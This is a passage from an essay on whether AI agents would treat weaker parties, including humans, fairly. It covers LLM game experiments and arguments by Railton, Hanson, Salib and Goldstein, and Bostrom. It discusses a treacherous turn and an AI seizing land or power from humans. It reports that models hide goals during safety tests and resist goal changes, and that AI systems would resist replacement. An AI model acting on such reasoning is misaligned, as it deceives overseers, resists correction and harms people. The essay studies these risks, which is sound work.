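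With two agents and $b = 15$, the selfish equilibrium is for each to produce 5 units and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five, after one cut its output first and the other followed. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other retaliated, then resumed cooperating as soon as its partner cut back. Cooperation faded as the game neared its end, and in the last round the agent chose its most profitable reply.

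Yao and colleagues then gave the two agents different valuations. The agents kept producing similar amounts when the gap was small, but both abruptly switched to selfish play when it was large. They suggest this happens because an agent will give up only a limited amount of profit to match its partner. If the partner produces 3.75, an agent with a valuation of 15 loses about 3.5 by matching this instead of choosing its best reply, but an agent with a valuation of 21 loses about 24.

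This looks like fairness that lasts only while the agents give up little for it, but the evidence is thin. Yao and colleagues don't report how large the gap was when the change happened, and the main experiments used one model. In another of their games, the instructions recommended cooperating and punishing anyone who took advantage. In their reasoning, agents who didn't know the others' payoffs assumed the others were like them. A rule of treating others equally is easier to follow when one assumes they are equals, and it may fail when they turn out not to be.

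### What can such games show about motive?

A known last round is the most useful test so far, because even models that otherwise cooperate perfectly among equals can fail it. With three of Borah's models, the four equals earned exactly $920 between them in every run, which is what they would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth. Taking $30 each cut their combined earnings for that last round from $80 to $40.

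In the last round, a king also faces nearly the same test that only the executor passed, because its partner is powerless and nobody else will find out. GPT-4o kings failed it. The test is imperfect, because the peasants had just made a grab of their own and a king might have been retaliating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, which is evidence against a purely instrumental motive. But its partner had as much power as it did, so it might be fair only to equals, like the club member.

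Language models pose a further difficulty because the points they give up by cooperating in a last round may mean nothing to them, whereas a person gives up money. A model may cooperate because decent people in stories do, or defect because textbooks recommend it. So we can't be certain from Claude's generosity or Gemini's sudden selfishness how either model would behave if it had something to gain. A model's written reasoning can help when it changes along with its behaviour, as it did for the GPT-4o king, but the model could also have learned to produce a suitable explanation.

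Varying the situation would provide better evidence. If a model treated powerless partners well in unfamiliar games, under different instructions and with nothing to gain, its behavior would be hard to explain as calculated self-interest or imitation of one famous experiment. Affonso's results suggest that researchers would have to repeat these tests for each new version of the model.

Such tests should also include people. In Akata and colleagues' study, GPT-4 played against people and cooperated with them more successfully when it first had to predict their moves. But those people had the same options as the model. Qian and colleagues kept people and models in separate groups, and the peasants in Borah's game were copies of the model that played the king. A more direct test of scope would have people play the peasants and compare what the king takes from them in the last round with what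 it takes from its own copies.

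## Would highly capable AI agents have reason to be fair to humans?

An experiment with human peasants would show how today's models treat people who can't resist them, but not whether a far more capable agent would have any reason to treat people well once it could do everything they do and no longer needed their permission. Several writers think such an agent might have a reason.

### Intelligence that grows through cooperation

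In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) asks how a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns, which roughly means reliably noticing things like harm and bad faith and responding appropriately. If engineers added ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, someone could remove that part without making the machine less intelligent. Railton suspects that intelligence and ethics develop together, at least in people.

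A baby has to trust its senses before it has evidence that they are reliable, and trust adults before it can learn from them. In effect, it cooperates on the first move and becomes choosier later. Toddlers help strangers who are struggling with a task, and they share the gains from working with someone. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair. According to Railton, a two-year-old working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, and humans pull ahead by learning from each other.

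On this view, children use much the same skills to predict what people will do as to work out what would hurt them. Ethical responsiveness might then be hard to remove from a machine without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton points out that psychopaths tend to have poor attention and impulse control, and to misjudge bad consequences for themselves as well as for others. He also expects machines to learn better in communities, since self-driving cars that pool their data will learn faster than cars that don't share it. He admits that "we can only speculate", but thinks humans are, from the perspective of learning, "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder".

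This is a good argument that a very capable agent would understand fairness, but a weaker one that it would care about fairness, because a con artist also needs to know what people want and fear. Railton answers that manipulative people can exploit a community of learners but couldn't build one. That may be true, but a community doesn't have to include everybody its members deal with. AI systems could share their data honestly with each other and still exploit humans, much as scientists have cooperated well with each other while treating laboratory animals as equipment. Railton notes that children come to prefer their own group as they grow more socially sophisticated, though he thinks shared activities can counteract this.

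The evidence about psychopaths is also hard to apply to machines, because the same disorder might damage a person's self-control and their concern for others even if neither depends on the other. Even if humans are more valuable as partners than as servants, an AI might have no use for them in either role.

### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he suggests that someone who had to move to another country would look for one where they could prosper without much fear of robbery, and wouldn't pay much attention to how its inhabitants answered surveys about values. Hanson thinks we should judge future robots the same way, by whether they keep the peace and make productive partners.

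Hanson compares humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees may have no skills to offer, but they can live on their savings if the locals respect property. He expects the robots' world to be so rich that humans could live comfortably on their savings, provided the robots apply the same law to humans as to each other.

Property rights protect retirees because the locals need those rights too, but only as long as nobody can easily exclude retirees from them. Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is meant to make a similar exclusion of humans less likely. He suggests that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions keep the peace for everyone. He accepts that robots' values make some difference, but thinks an obsession with them distracts people from more useful precautions.

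One reply, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. The paper compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of being what the economy most wanted to please. Hanson could agree and still prefer law as a precaution, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the right values.

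An AI can also be built to respect the law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first" approach to aligning AI with human objectives and values. An AI that wanted to obey the law would need less policing than one that obeyed only for fear of punishment, because humans would be safe from the second only while someone was able and willing to punish it.

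### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law to make peace between humans and AI systems more beneficial than conflict. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have some goals humans don't share, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner would benefit from replacing it with one that does more of what the owner wants, so a system that expects to be replaced has a reason to resist.

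In their model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so humans and AIs both attack. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein don't think giving AIs a right not to be shut down would solve the problem either, since humans would gain by revoking it later.

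They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a deal that small, and the two sides can then make another. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, both will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

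That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but if the discount factor is too low, no number of deals is enough. An endless series of deals is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$, the discount factor from one deal to the next, is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. The threshold is less extreme than it looks if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, each side would have to give next year about 80% of the weight it gives to this year.

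Trade also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side should trade only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation of peace.

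A foreseeable end to trade would be harder to deal with. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew roughly when the AI would stop needing humans, humans would have a reason to attack before then, and the AI would have a reason to attack first.

Rights would also make it possible to punish an AI. A fine wouldn't deter a system that expects its owner to delete it anyway, but it could deter one that has property to lose. This seems an advantage of the proposal, at least while courts are strong enough to collect fines.

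Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both groups in these cases still had something to offer, so the findings are weak evidence about how a group would treat a partner it no longer needs.

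### Fair only while it pays

The opposing view is that a highly capable AI could behave fairly for years without caring about fairness. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argue that great intelligence can serve almost any goal. An agent with goals unrelated to human welfare would have reason to keep its promises while humans could shut it down. Once they couldn't, it would keep only the promises that still helped it. Bostrom calls a sudden change of this kind a treacherous turn.

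Good behaviour before AIs could dispense with humans would be weak evidence of fairness afterwards, because a sincerely fair AI and a patient selfish one could have identical records. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments suggesting that some language models already hide their goals during safety tests and behave as intended only when they think someone is testing them. These models were far from able to dispense with humans, but the experiments show that a model can pass a test without revealing its motives.

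Salib and Goldstein partly agree with this view. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. But they think there is a wide range of abilities below that level, and that humans could stay useful even to an AI that was better than them at everything.

### When taking beats trading

Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which they explain with a lawyer called Alice and an accountant called Betty. Alice earns \$1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her \$500 in lost legal work. Betty would take an hour and charge \$300, so Alice is better off hiring her, even though Alice is faster at taxes. An AI might similarly hire humans for jobs it could do better itself, if its computing power were worth more elsewhere.

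But comparative advantage explains why Alice would rather hire Betty than do the job herself, not why she would rather hire Betty than rob her. If Alice could take over Betty's office without any trouble and make more than \$200 from it, she would gain more than she saves by hiring Betty.

To see the same problem with an AI, suppose a human owns land and produces 1 unit of goods from it each year. The AI could produce 5 units from the same land. Any rent between 1 and 5 would leave both better off than if the human kept working the land alone. The table uses a rent of 2.

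| What the AI does | AI gets each year | Human gets each year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0 | 1 |
| Rents the land for 2 units | 3 | 2 |
| Seizes the land | 5, minus the cost of seizing and holding it | 0 |

The AI gains more from trading with the human than from leaving the human alone, but it gains even more from seizing the land unless doing so costs it at least 2 units a year. In general, seizing the land saves the AI the rent, so seizing is better for it than trading whenever seizing costs less than the rent.

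If seizing the land has only a one-off cost, the AI should compare that cost with all the rent it would otherwise pay. A rent of 2 units a year is worth 20 units in total with a discount factor of 0.9, and 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to seize the land. Patience favoured cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here the AI loses nothing later by seizing the land, because the land is just as productive without its owner.

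The answer changes if the AI needs the human's work as well as the land. It then has to compare the value of that work with what it could do with the resources that keep the human alive. Suppose the work is worth 1 unit to the AI, and the human uses energy from which the AI could produce 5. If the AI is short of energy, it loses 4 units by keeping the human. If it has plenty of energy but is short of computer chips, it loses almost nothing, because humans don't need chips to survive, and hiring the human frees some chips for more valuable work.

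Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", but that an AI short of chips might trade with humans for a very long time. It is hard to say which shortage is more likely, and the answer could change, because an AI that built enough chips might then run short of energy to power them.

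The rent might also become trivial. If the AI learned to produce 500 units from the land and still paid a rent of 2, it would give up only 0.4% of its output. This helps Hanson's case, because a slight reluctance to steal or a small risk of reprisal would be enough to make paying worthwhile. But the AI would still need some such reason to pay. Billionaires generally don't give a hundred dollars to every stranger in the street, even though they wouldn't notice the loss.

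Humans could try to make theft less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein mention a device that would destroy resources valuable to AI if an AI takeover succeeded. If it worked, seizing the land would gain the AI nothing. But a much more capable AI might disable the device first, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

### Would AI systems police one another?

The discussion so far has assumed a single AI. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to Hanson's argument, considers what would happen if there were many. It describes law as an agreement by a large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone who tries to dominate a weaker party must face everyone else. If many powerful AI systems had such an agreement, humans might be safe under it even though they contributed almost nothing to enforcing it.

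The agreement could last without any sympathy for humans. An AI that wanted to rob them would have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plan, and anyone it approached would risk punishment for joining. Even a successful robbery would set a dangerous precedent, because any of the robbers could be the next target.

Suppose humans and 99 groups of AI systems each own a hundredth of the world's wealth. If the AI groups divided the humans' share, each would become about 1% richer. But if doing so set a precedent that gave each group more than a 1% chance of losing everything later, none would gain on average. Humans would be safer the less they owned, because the AI groups would gain less by taking it.

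The visible difference between humans and AI weakens this argument. According to the essay, a sharp dividing line makes it easier for the strong to expect each other's support. It also makes a robbery look like a special case, so the robbers may think their own risk of being robbed next is well under 1%. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human–machine combinations, and warns strongly against separate laws for humans and AI. These measures might blur the line a little, but in the bargaining models a visible tag was enough to create unequal customs even between groups with equal power.

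History offers some support for this worry. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which could rob a minority while appearing to enforce the law by taking the property of wealthy merchants accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, which harmed the wider economy, but the Inquisition continued anyway.

Copying would make policing much less reliable. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would be best understood as a single decision-maker. If that decision-maker were stronger than everyone else combined, no one could police it. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and privacy, since an AI could use these to become much stronger before anyone noticed.

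Copies of an AI might still treat each other very well, as Alger and Weibull's model predicts for agents that mostly meet their own kind. But an AI can easily tell a copy from a human, so its kindness to copies needn't extend to humans.

### Motives that others can read

An AI has more reason to be sincerely fair if humans can tell what its motives are before they give it power. At first, humans control the computers, money and legal permissions an AI would need. They are in the position Ann was in when Ben asked to borrow her coins. If humans could tell which AI systems would stay fair once nothing forced them to, a sincere system would get opportunities that a calculating one wouldn't.

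People usually judge character by what others do. In Railton's informal polls of his students, 70% to 80% said they would trust a roommate less for pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. If the roommate had pulled a lever to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, most said it wouldn't affect their trust. The students seem to have asked what sort of person would do each thing. Judging other people this way may work reasonably well, but an AI could learn which actions win people's trust and perform them to win it. Humans would need evidence about its motives that it couldn't fake.

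AI systems might also be able to read each other's motives, but this wouldn't necessarily help humans, since Danielson's reciprocal cooperator used the same ability to pick out harmless partners to exploit.

### Values that can be rewritten

Unlike Ben, an AI that could rewrite its own goals could make itself honest to get the loan. But it could also change back once it had the coins, so humans would have reason to trust the change only if they knew the AI couldn't reverse it.

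An AI that already valued fairness for its own sake would have a reason not to remove that value, because it would expect to act less fairly afterwards. A selfish AI would likewise have a reason not to become fair unless someone rewarded it. An AI would therefore tend to keep whatever values it had when it gained the ability to change itself. Salib and Goldstein report that existing models already resist some human attempts to change their goals, which suggests that mistakes in an AI's values could be hard to correct even before it gains that ability.

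So it matters what AI systems learn while humans still have power over them. Railton hopes that machines will "grow up socially" by working with humans as partners, and that the habits they acquire will last. This could give them an intrinsic motive to be fair, but the motive might not cover everyone. An AI that had only ever worked with people who could complain, leave or switch it off might, like the club member who never thought about the cleaners, overlook people who can't do any of these things.

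To learn the executor's kind of fairness, an AI would presumably have to interact with partners who couldn't refuse or retaliate, and learn to treat them well anyway. But its trainers would still be watching, so it might learn to care about the powerless, or it might learn only that powerful observers care about them. The AI would behave the same way in either case until the observers lost their power.

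### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

An AI that had nothing to fear from humans might still be at risk if it met something stronger than itself. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a "Meta-Golden Rule" proposed by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge clearly remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had written it. He called it a wonderful idea, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it because the payoff was so hard to explain in terms of game theory.

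A rough explanation is possible. Suppose treating humans well costs an AI an amount $c$. Let $b$ be how much better off the AI would be if a superior treated it well in return, and let $p$ be the chance that this happens because of how it treated humans. Then kindness pays when

$$pb > c.$$

If looking after humans would use a thousandth of everything the AI owned, and a hostile superior would take all of it, looking after them would be worthwhile as long as $p$ was more than one in a thousand. The AI might see a one-in-ten chance that it would meet a superior, a one-in-ten chance that the superior would then find out how it had treated humans, and a one-in-ten chance that the superior would reward it for treating them well. Multiplying these makes $p$ exactly one in a thousand, so the AI would be indifferent.

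The AI also has to consider superiors who would prefer that it not be kind to humans. Such a superior might despise an AI for wasting resources on humans, or might have wanted those resources for itself. If the AI had no idea which kind of superior was more likely, the two possibilities would cancel out and it would have no reason to be kind.

Good's rule would be more plausible if superiors had a reason to follow it too. Each might treat its inferiors well for fear of how a still stronger agent would treat it. But if one agent knew that it was the strongest of all, it would have no such reason. The agent just below it would expect no reward for kindness, and neither would the next one down. The argument fails in the same way that cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. It can work only if even the strongest agent is unsure whether it is the strongest.

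Uncertainty doesn't guarantee kindness, because universal exploitation is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects superiors to exploit them whatever they do, nobody gains by treating inferiors well. Humans could already apply the rule to animals, but Salib and Goldstein point out that large-scale mistreatment of animals on factory farms is legal and common. The possibility of a stronger observer evidently hasn't stopped it.

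In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) gives reasons to take stronger observers seriously. He thinks there is probably a cosmic host, by which he means whatever agents have the most influence over the cosmos. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, beings running our world as a simulation, or gods. He thinks the host may also have its own norms, which its members could develop by dealing with each other directly, or by predicting each other's choices and acting on those predictions without ever meeting.

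He argues that we should build superintelligent AI that respects such norms, partly for moral reasons and partly because the host might affect our interests. He expects a superintelligence to recognise the prudential reasons for complying, but thinks it might not act on the moral ones unless it had moral motives.

An AI's willingness to comply would also depend on how much it valued additional resources. Bostrom notes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences might give up a little to protect the rest from a more powerful agent, but an AI that always valued twice the resources twice as much would have less reason to do so.

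Even if there are cosmic norms, they might not protect humans. Bostrom leaves open whether the host would give every civilisation an equal say or give more weight to the powerful. He also warns against caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth, so a good cosmic citizen might sometimes put other interests ahead of ours. If the norms resembled Nash's bargaining solution, the weak could do badly even if everyone followed them.

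*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions several of Bostrom's assumptions, including that advanced aliens would be rational and want to expand, and that aliens and AI would come to think in similar ways. These are large assumptions to make about beings nobody has observed. The argument still has some value, because a small chance of reward or punishment may be enough, but the assumptions make it very hard to say whether the chance is large enough or even which behaviour the host would reward.

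An AI might also become less uncertain as it learned more. Bostrom acknowledges that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. An AI confident that no superior would ever judge it would be in the position of Pinker's Galactic Overlord, and any remaining reason to be fair to humans would have to come from its own values.
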